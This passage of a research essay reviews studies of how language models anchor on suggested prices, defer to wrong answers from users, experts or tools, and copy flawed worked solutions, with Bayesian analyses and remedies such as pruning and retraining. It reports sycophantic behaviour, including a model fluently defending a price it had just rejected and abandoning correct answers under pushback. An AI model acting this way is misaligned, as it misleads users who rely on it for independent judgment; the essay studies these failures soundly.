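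The brief had not changed, and it still placed the shirt among the premium basics. The margin is correct, but $48 already gave 75 per cent, well above the target, and a higher price always improves the margin if you ignore whether anyone will pay it. The claim about winning customers holds for only part of the range in the brief. At $160 each shirt earns $148 over its cost, so winning a customer for $25 to $40 uses up the profit on 0.17 to 0.27 of a shirt. A user who saw only the second answer would have little reason to suspect that the price came before the argument for it.

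This exchange is unusual, though Cohen and Hage-Youssef call it representative. Claude adopted the intern's $160 after one challenge in only 2.5 per cent of the conversations that included it, and its first price here, $48, is more than three standard deviations below its average. The exchange is more useful as an example of how fluently the model can defend a price it has just rejected.

### A vaguer brief

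A model with less information should rely more on advice. To test this, Cohen and Hage-Youssef reused the first design with two less detailed briefs and only the three suggested prices closest to each model's usual answer. One brief replaced exact figures with ranges, such as a unit cost of $9 to $15. The other left out the target margin and the cost of winning a customer.

The weights mostly rose a little. Claude's rose from 0.46 to about 0.52 at $52 under both weaker briefs, and from 0.45 to between 0.47 and 0.49 at $78. GPT's rose from 0.45 to 0.65 at $47 but fell slightly at $70, from 0.88 to 0.82 under one brief and 0.86 under the other. Exact adoption changed more in some cases. With the two cost figures missing, Claude adopted $78 in 27.2 per cent of runs, up from 14.8 per cent, even though its average shift fell from $6.41 to $6.00. Its control answer had risen to $65.87, so it was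 already closer to $78.

These changes are too mild to show how much good information protects a model from anchoring. Both briefs kept the competitors' price ranges, which probably influence the answer most, and the control answers were about as tightly grouped as before. If the models were hardly less certain of their own price, they had little reason to rely more on a suggested one. The weaker briefs were also never tested with the implausible prices, where a missing constraint could have mattered most.

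### Whether following a consultant is a mistake

The T-shirt had not gone on sale, so it has no true price, and the brief supports a range of reasonable answers. If McKinsey has surveyed customers and suggests $78, a strategist who ignored the figure would be doing a poor job. Under the variance rule from the first section, Claude's weight of 0.63 on McKinsey's figure would be right if McKinsey's error variance were about 0.6 times Claude's, and its weight of 0.30 on the intern's figure would be right if the intern's error variance were 2.3 times Claude's. Both assumptions are plausible. GPT's weight of 0.52 on the intern's figure is harder to defend, since it would be right only if the intern were slightly more accurate than GPT.

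*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports an even stronger effect when a model is asked about invented quantities. The open model gpt-oss-120B could know nothing about these quantities, and its anchoring index was between 0.90 and 1.01. Bose similarly points out that returning the suggested number is arguably rational when it is the only information available. On general-knowledge questions, the same model ignored suggested numbers, with a median index of exactly zero. Pricing falls between these extremes, because the brief gives the model some knowledge but doesn't settle the answer.

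The source's motives also matter. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models acting as sellers open a negotiation above their target price. A buyer who moves toward that opening price loses money, so resisting it is clearly better, and the reasoning model they tested was less susceptible to it. A company's own consultants have no such reason to overstate the price.

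To say how much the answers should move, we would need to know how often interns and consultants get prices wrong, and the pricing experiment has no figure for that. *Same Person, Different Advice* had a reliability figure for its users' answers, but its claim that the models' investment advice moved too much still rests on five assumptions.

Some of the behavior is still wrong whatever the best price is. McKinsey's suggestion of $100 raised Claude's average to $72 when it came first and to $95 when it came as a challenge. That $23 difference is large for a change of order, and the challenge didn't address Claude's reasons, though a user who returns to a number after seeing those reasons has arguably given some evidence for it. GPT's answer of $63 to the intern's $58 is also wrong, because two estimates of about $57 and $58 give no reason to charge more than either.

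Even a well-judged update can mislead a user who takes it for an independent second opinion. Suppose a manager tells Claude that McKinsey suggested $78, gets an answer of $72 and splits the difference at $75. Without the suggestion, Claude would have said about $64, and the midpoint would have been $71. The manager has therefore given McKinsey's figure about 80 per cent of the weight instead of the intended half.

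## A wrong answer to a factual question

Unlike a launch price, a factual question has a right answer, so an experimenter can see whether a draft caused or corrected a model's mistake. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly unaided, added a sentence in favor of a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to that option.

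In the simplest version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named the wrong option. In others, the user reported that a friend had picked it, or cited a professor, a textbook or several sources that agreed. In one version, the model had to call a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

All these sources led the models to adopt wrong answers. The user's own belief did so more often than an unnamed third party's, but far less often than an expert's or a textbook's. The ranking resembles the one for T-shirt prices, where McKinsey had more influence than an intern. The tool result was particularly influential. Most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user reported what the tool had returned, so they seem to have responded mainly to the idea that the answer had been looked up and less to the technical channel.

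Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source was correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. In another test, the user and a more credible source backed two different wrong options in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The researchers swapped the two options and the order of the sentences, which ruled out the explanation that one option was more tempting. This result covers only the runs in which a model changed its answer, so it does not show how often models did so.

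### When a model should give up its answer

Suppose a question has ten options. The model gives option A a probability of 0.90, B 0.02 and each of the other eight 0.01. A source then says the answer is B. The source is right 70 per cent of the time, and its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong options.

If B is correct, the source names it with probability 0.70. If some other option is correct, the source names B with probability 0.30 / 9, or about 0.033. Bayes' rule multiplies these figures by the starting probabilities:

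- A: 0.90 × 0.033 = 0.030
- B: 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014
- the other eight together: 0.08 × 0.033 = 0.0027

Dividing each product by their sum gives A 64 per cent and B 30 per cent. The model should keep its answer, with much less confidence than before. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Accuracy of the source | A | B | Other eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 4% | 8% |
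| 50% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| 70% | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% | 62% | 3% |

B overtakes A once the source's accuracy passes about 83 per cent. Even the source that is right only 20 per cent of the time deserves a little weight, because guessing at random among ten options would be right only 10 per cent of the time.

The result depends heavily on which wrong answers the source tends to give. Shapira and colleagues used the wrong option that another model rated most plausible, and a real expert might well make the same mistake. If half the errors of the 90 per cent source were B, it would name B with probability 0.05 when A was correct. A would then remain more likely than B, by about 67 per cent to 27. The calculation also assumes that the model is right nine times out of ten when it gives an answer a probability of 0.90, but many models are less accurate than their probabilities imply.

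Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for what is warranted, without assuming that models follow it. They decline to say how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise should carry. To argue that models give users too much weight, they rely on the clearest examples, where a user names an option that the model would otherwise reject, without stating any support for it.

### Resisting false claims and accepting true ones

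A model could get a good score on false claims by never changing its mind. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source name the correct option. These made up half of the new set. The adoption rates for the two Claude models were:

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
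| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These are not error rates, because half of the suggestions were correct. On this set, a model would get half of the questions right whether it ignored every suggestion or adopted every one.

Still, the averages limit what could have happened in each half. For Sonnet 5 to reach 98 per cent overall, it must have adopted at least 96 per cent of the credible source's wrong answers and, by the same arithmetic, at least 56 per cent of the user's. Opus 5 must have turned down at least 46 per cent of the credible source's corrections. Anyone who picked Opus 5 for its resistance to users would therefore also get a model that often ignores correct information from a textbook.

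The source of a claim also affected Sonnet 5 more. Its adoption rate rose by 20 points when a credible source replaced the user, compared with 6 points for Opus 5. A test that used only users' false claims would have missed this difference and ranked Opus 5 as the better model.

Shapira and colleagues found the same link when they tried to make individual models less sycophantic. They used system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that warned against agreeing with the user and didn't mention other sources. With the open models, they also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers. When these measures made a model adopt the user's suggestions less often, it tended to adopt the credible source's less often too. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

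In these prompts, the credible source offers only a name and a verdict. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage. They then trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without support. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in fell by 32.9 points after this training. But its rate of using evidence to correct its own mistakes also fell, by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the evidence as a personal view.

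The trade-off is not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in by 41.9 points and raised its rate of evidence-based correction by about 10 points. Training on both goals together improved both behaviors on three of four datasets for this model, but on only one of four for Qwen3-8B, which gave in on just 17 per cent of its correct answers before any of this training. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that training can separate the two behaviors, though no known method does so reliably.

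### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviors might rise and fall together because they depend on the same parts of the model. To find out, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given in to a user, and estimated how removing each weight would affect those replies. The estimate for a weight *w* is

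−*w* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

where the loss is higher the less likely the model is to produce the reply. A large positive value means that setting the weight to zero should make the sycophantic reply less likely. They made a similar estimate on 512 ordinary examples and protected the weights that mattered most there. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible.

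| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed under user influence | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Answers changed when the user objects afterwards | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| Shift toward a user's wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Shift toward a reliable source's correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 57.0% | 57.7% | 67.9% | 64.3% |

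The shifts are in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left the rate in the top row almost unchanged.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources that were right, although none of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. In Llama, the influence of a user's wrong answers fell by 35 per cent, while the influence of a source's corrections fell by 53 per cent. In Qwen, the drops were 42 and 25 per cent respectively. By this measure, using the procedure as a remedy would do more harm than good in Llama. Shapira and colleagues use it to study the mechanism rather than to fix the model.

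They also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. The weights it found overlapped with those for sycophancy by 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen. Two searches for sycophancy with different examples overlapped by 85 and 70 per cent, while a search for factual recall overlapped with sycophancy by about 1 per cent. The two behaviors therefore share some weights, but less than half as many as the two sycophancy searches shared. Some of the shared weights may just carry any option named in a sentence through to the answer. The factual-recall comparison can't rule this out, because its questions contained no such sentence.

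A system prompt telling Llama to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing had a larger effect than pruning did, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score much more. With the prompt, Llama changed only 21.8 per cent of its answers, while its MMLU score fell from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent. The same prompt barely helped Qwen.

### Does a model agree to win approval?

The older explanation of sycophancy is that assistants learn it from people's preferences during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the assistant will learn to tell them so.

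Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known support for this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of assistants at the time fell by up to 27 per cent. The researchers also analyzed 15,000 human comparisons of replies and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent, and people also favored truthful replies. The researchers concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

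Later data suggest that the human preference for agreement is even weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. In the newest collection, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A model trained on such data could still learn to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

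*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that preference training reweights the replies a model already gives. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 30 per cent of its replies, and training doubles the weight of each agreeing reply relative to the rest. Agreement rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46 per cent. If the model had agreed in only 1 per cent of its replies, agreement would rise to just 2 per cent. Preference training can therefore greatly increase agreement on questions where the model is unsure, but adds little where it is confident.

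In the October experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested directly for approval-seeking by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. The models had understood the setup, because they answered questions about it correctly and used the information in a side task where it affected their score.

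This result counts against the idea that a model works out who is watching and flatters them. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of training, since a model that learned to agree because people rewarded agreement could still do so when no one is watching. Both versions of the prompt also specified that only factual correctness would affect the score, so neither gave the model a reason to please anyone.

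There is also some evidence that models change their answers partly to agree with the user. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities on questions without clear answers, such as whether an act is moral. They attributed the same opinion to either an unnamed person or the user, and the models shifted further toward it when it was the user's. The October experiment found the same difference on factual questions. Treating claims as evidence doesn't obviously explain this difference, since a user asking for help is no more likely to be right than a friend.

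### What each stage of training adds

If models learned deference through approval, it should be weak before preference training and strong after it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families. These included base models, models trained to imitate example replies, and models that had also gone through preference training.

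Yao and colleagues separate two quantities that an adoption rate combines. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before anyone suggests it, measured as the log ratio of their probabilities. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

In the ten-option example, the gap between A and B is ln(0.90 / 0.02), or 3.8. By Bayes' rule, the source that is right 70 per cent of the time should push by ln 21, or 3.0, which is too little to change the answer. The 90 per cent source should push by ln 81, or 4.4, which is enough.

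Training after the base stage made the models' leads between two and twenty times larger, though their accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. "I think the answer is B" still influenced the finished models about as much as the base models, but the larger leads meant that they changed their answers less often. The larger leads also made their wrong answers harder to correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad acknowledge that this could explain part of the contrast between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may be less likely to change its first answers without being any better at judging claims.

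The base models already ranked sources much as the versions with later training did. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, for each model family on four datasets. The direction was the same before and after the later training in 196 of 200 cases. The base models can't have learned this ranking from human approval, since nobody had yet trained them on human preferences. They presumably learned it from ordinary text, in which professors tend to be right.

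The results were different when the user objected to a correct answer in conversation by writing, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, but the finished models typically gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most certain ones. When the user named an alternative instead, the models with later training switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the first answer. Several switched almost as often when they had been certain as when they had been unsure, which Yao and colleagues call compliance rather than updating on evidence.

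Even this behavior doesn't come mainly from training on approval. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example replies gave in the most, and preference training reduced the problem. But in the OLMo 2 family, each training stage made it worse. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

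The two teams disagree about base models, however. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions 59 to 78 per cent of the time, more often than the finished models did. Differences in the objections probably explain this. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals progressed from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues' base models resisted an objection that included no reason or alternative answer, but when a user named an alternative, the Llama base model switched about half the time.

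Evidence from inside the models supports treating a user who suggests a different answer separately from one who only objects. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a small set of components early in Llama-3.1-8B that carry a user's stated opinion, whether it comes before or after the model's first answer. "Are you sure?" relies on a different set. The pruning experiment fits this in Llama, where it weakened the effect of a user's wrong suggestion by 35 per cent but that of a user's doubt by only 11 per cent. In Qwen, however, it weakened both by about 40 per cent.

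All of these stage-by-stage results come from small open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of each answer. Models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. In the small models, approval seems able to strengthen deference but does not seem to be its main source.

### When a student only asks

A draft can anchor a model without claiming that any answer is correct. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is true whatever the answer is. It pushed the models toward B between 50% and 100% as much as a professor saying that B was correct.

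Students often suggest an answer when they ask a question. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 questions from MMLU, adding openings such as "Is it distance decay?" or "I'm thinking it's either" followed by two options. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, became up to 14.7 percentage points more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer and up to 15 points less accurate when the student mentioned only wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by about 8 points between the best and worst cases. GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, but it switched to an option the student had mentioned on 6.2 per cent of questions, compared with 4.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

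On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7 per cent. When the student asked about C, the model gave C 98.9 per cent. When the student was wavering between A and D, the probability of D rose from its initial 14.2 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

A student's question carries some information, since students tend to ask about answers they find plausible. But the model's accuracy falls when students ask about a wrong answer, which is when they most need correcting. The model is more accurate for students who already have the right answer, though its confirmation partly echoes their own question.

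## A wrong worked solution

Unlike a bare answer, a worked solution gives a model steps to check. If a student just writes "I think it's B", the model can only compare that answer with its own. If the student includes the working, the model can look for the first mistake and discard what follows. A wrong worked solution should therefore be easier to resist than a wrong bare answer, but it also gives the model much more to copy.

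*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on problems from eight sets of reasoning tasks. Each prompt contained a problem and one or two failed solutions. The model had to go through each solution step by step, stop at the first fatal error, label the solution correct or incorrect, and then write a complete solution of its own. It could reuse sound ideas. The prompt didn't attribute the failed solutions to anyone, so the model had no user to agree with or expert to defer to. The control prompt contained only the problem and a request to think step by step.

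Four of the sets are the 2024 and 2025 editions of two math competitions, AIME (a US high-school exam) and HMMT (a tournament at Harvard and MIT). The others are GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), CRUXEval-I (finding an input that makes a program return a given output) and Game of 24 (a number puzzle).

### Ten problems out of thirty

To get realistic errors, Cheng and colleagues first ran the eight open models without drafts and picked the three best on each set. They used the incorrect solutions from those three as drafts, and kept only the problems on which the three had produced at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. This left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, 13 of 30 in AIME 2025 and 569 of 2,629 in MMLU-Redux.

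The filter makes sense, since strong models produce no wrong drafts for problems they always solve. But it selects problems that models solve only some of the time, where a draft can most easily change the answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 72.7 per cent of the whole AIME 2024 exam without a draft, but only 51.9 per cent of the ten selected problems. One wrong draft cut its score on those ten to 17.5 per cent. If wrong drafts did no harm on the other 20 problems, its score on the whole exam would fall by about 11 points, compared with 34 on the selected ten. Each model answered each problem 16 times, but ten problems are still a small sample.

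These results show the range:

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CRUXEval-I | 89.2% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
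| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

Cheng and colleagues put the losses at 10 to 20 per cent, which understates them for some tasks. On Game of 24 and MMLU-Redux, one wrong draft lowered every open model's score by more than 20 points. On HMMT 2024, two of the weakest models improved slightly. They were given drafts from stronger models, so even a failed solution may have contained steps they could not have found alone.

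The proprietary models were tested only on the math competitions because of the cost. GPT-5 lost about six points on each of the 2025 competitions and almost nothing on the 2024 ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly every HMMT 2025 problem with or without a draft, probably because its confidence in its answers was too high for a draft to change them. Owusu and Feldman found the same effect with irrelevant numbers. The Gemini figures need checking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have identical scores in all three AIME 2025 conditions and identical control scores on both HMMT sets, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

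### The instruction to check

The main test added both a wrong draft and an instruction to verify it to the control prompt. When Cheng and colleagues kept the draft but removed the instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 17.5 to 41.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 18.8 to 46.6 per cent on AIME 2025. Without a draft, it scored about 52 per cent on each. Most of its loss on these exams therefore depended on the instruction to verify the draft.

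Checking helped with other models and tasks. Nemotron-32B scored 49.4 per cent on GPQA when it had to verify the draft and 39.4 per cent when it didn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest that checking helps a model notice mistakes but also lengthens its response, which can hurt performance. Their results don't support a general rule that users should ask a model to check a draft first.

Sampling more answers doesn't remove the effect of a wrong draft. With five attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B found the right answer at least once 83 per cent of the time without a draft and 40 per cent of the time with a wrong one. Its accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas taking the majority answer from independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

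### Copied structure in the Game of 24

Contextual drag also includes copying a failed solution's structure. Cheng and colleagues measured this in the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. In an example from the paper, the numbers are 1, 1, 12 and 13, and the failed attempt (−1 + 13) + (12 + 1) makes 25.

We can write the same attempt as (13 − 1) + (12 + 1) and draw it as a tree. A plus sign sits at the top, with a minus sign and another plus sign below it, and the four numbers at the bottom. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Here are two correct answers and their distances from the failed attempt:

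- (13 − 1) + (12 × 1) is at distance 1, because only one plus sign has to become a times sign.
- (13 − 1 × 1) + 12 is at distance 4. The lower plus sign and the 1 beneath it have to go, and a times sign and a 1 have to appear under the minus sign.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far models' solutions were from a failed draft. On average, the solutions were closer to the draft when the models were given it than when they were not. This remained true when the researchers removed the sentence inviting the models to reuse sound ideas. The models seem to have reworked the draft's expression instead of searching from scratch.

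An answer can be close to a failed draft and still be correct. In the example, a model that copied the draft's structure and fixed one sign would be right. The average distance also doesn't separate partial reuse from exact copying, because exact copies, at distance 0, would lower it too. No comparable measure exists for the competition problems, so the claim that models copy the structure of a failed proof or calculation rests on an analogy with this puzzle.

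Correct solutions can have a similar effect. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correct programs that used a different strategy from the usual one, such as recursion in place of dynamic programming. The models tended to repeat the supplied approach, though other solutions would have worked. The test used only five problems, but it suggests that a draft can narrow a model's search even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

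### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Perhaps the models fail only because they don't notice the error. To test this, Cheng and colleagues told them several times in capital letters that the draft's answer was incorrect, and not to copy it. In a separate analysis of the original test, they kept only the runs in which the model had itself labeled the draft incorrect. The results for AIME 2024 were:

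| Model | No draft | Unlabeled wrong draft | Draft labeled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

The label helped Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B but not GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four math competitions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

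On a four-option question, labeling the draft as wrong rules out one option, so a model that uses the label well should beat its own control score. Five of the six models with labeled drafts did so on MMLU-Redux, but all six stayed below their control scores on GPQA, which also has four options.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when models revised their own answers. The models had to choose which of four lines of reasoning explained a given answer to a math problem. The researchers then told each model whether its first choice was right, without revealing the correct one. A model that ruled out its wrong choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 per cent of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 per cent and GPT-4o 33 per cent, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large each corrected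 only 17 per cent.

The last column of the table needs some caution, because a model is more likely to spot a wrong draft in runs where it understands the problem, and those runs would have gone better anyway. This selection may explain part of Nemotron-32B's rise above its control score. It also makes GPT-OSS-20B's 23-point loss more striking, since the model had correctly rejected the draft in those runs. In the Game of 24, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B recovered its full accuracy in such runs, although the models' solutions generally remained closer to the failed drafts. Copying a draft's structure and getting the answer wrong are therefore separate effects.

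*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 rebus puzzles (pictures that stand for a word or phrase). The models often detected that a candidate answer conflicted with the clues, but depending on the model, between 33 and 67 per cent of the reasoning traces with such a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. The researchers then restarted Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max from the point where they had detected a conflict, with or without their earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning lowered the rate at which they kept a wrong candidate by 31.7 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 38.6 points for Qwen 3.8 Max. The number of correct answers rose only modestly, and the models made more errors where their earlier answer had been right. These drafts were the models' own partial reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much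 a user's failed solution would affect them.

### Deleting, revising or filtering the draft

The most reliable remedy is to delete the draft and ask again. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined conversations in which false claims had swayed a model. Deleting or cutting off the earlier conversation restored the model's normal behavior in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, while retractions and instructions to start afresh worked in only 2.

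Deletion also discards anything useful in the draft, so Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of keeping it. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in view. In the second, it wrote a general strategy before seeing the draft, used that strategy to keep only the useful steps, and then solved the problem from those.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
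|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0% | 16.9% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6% | 40.5% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 39.1% |

Filtering worked better than revising on most tasks, probably because its strategy came from a prompt that didn't include the draft. The fairest baseline for both methods is the run without a checking instruction, since their final step left that instruction out too. Against that baseline, filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on HMMT 2025 by less than 4 points, rather than 25. Filtering takes three calls to the model and revising takes two, so a user could instead use the same number of calls for independent attempts without the draft. Cheng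 and colleagues report these results only for wrong drafts, so we don't know how much of a correct solution the filter would keep.

### Training a model to start afresh, and its cost

Correct drafts help GPT-OSS-20B a great deal. It solved 73.1 per cent of the selected AIME 2024 problems with a correct solution in view, compared with 51.9 per cent alone and 17.5 per cent with a wrong one. On these figures, seeing a draft pays off only if drafts are right more than about 62 per cent of the time, because

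0.62 × 73.1 + 0.38 × 17.5 ≈ 52.

The three models that supplied the AIME 2024 drafts solved about 72 per cent of these problems on average. If Cheng and colleagues had drawn their drafts at random instead of planting only wrong ones, GPT-OSS-20B would have scored roughly 58 per cent. That is better than it did alone, so using the drafts would have been reasonable. But copying every draft would have scored about 72 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B followed wrong drafts too often and did not take full advantage of correct ones. The 58 per cent estimate is rough, because the models that wrote the drafts get some problems wrong more often than others.

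Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to treat the two kinds of draft differently. They assembled 40,000 examples with correct drafts, in which the model verified the draft and reused its answer. In another 40,000, it found the draft wrong and then followed a line of reasoning that it had originally produced without any draft. The training had a large cost:

| Competition | Wrong draft, before → after | Correct draft, before → after | Training helps if fewer drafts are correct than |
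|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 51% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 19% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 19% |

The last column gives the share of correct drafts at which the gains and losses cancel out. On AIME 2024, the trained model gains 23.1 points on wrong drafts and loses 22.5 on correct ones, so training improves its overall accuracy only if at least about half of the drafts are wrong. On AIME 2025, more than nine in ten would have to be wrong. After training, the model's accuracy with a correct draft was mostly close to or below the original model's accuracy with no draft. Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off on some datasets when they trained models to resist unsupported objections.

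Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points when models were given wrong drafts. Nam and colleagues had more success when they planted wrong answers in the training prompts. Given bad contexts, their small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) did 43 to 60 per cent better than models trained the same way without planted errors.

### A plausible justification

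None of these experiments separates the effect of the wrong answer from that of the argument for it. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tried to separate the two using 20 counterintuitive probability problems. They tested eight groups of models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without any suggestion, the models averaged 59 per cent.

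One of the problems is a disguised version of the Monty Hall puzzle. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep that a billionaire will pay a fortune for, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep and reveals the ordinary one. In the classic puzzle the contestant should switch doors, but here it is better to stay. If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host had to show the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host would show the ordinary sheep half the time, so the probability of picking the car and then seeing the ordinary sheep is 1/6. Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. A fluent account of the classic solution would look convincing but lead to the wrong answer.

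Avena and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to each problem in one of three forms:

- A bare wrong answer of the kind that human intuition tends to produce reduced accuracy by 11 per cent.
- The same answer with a fallacious justification that the researchers wrote themselves reduced it by 7 per cent.
- A wrong answer and justification that one of the models had produced earlier reduced it by 34 per cent.

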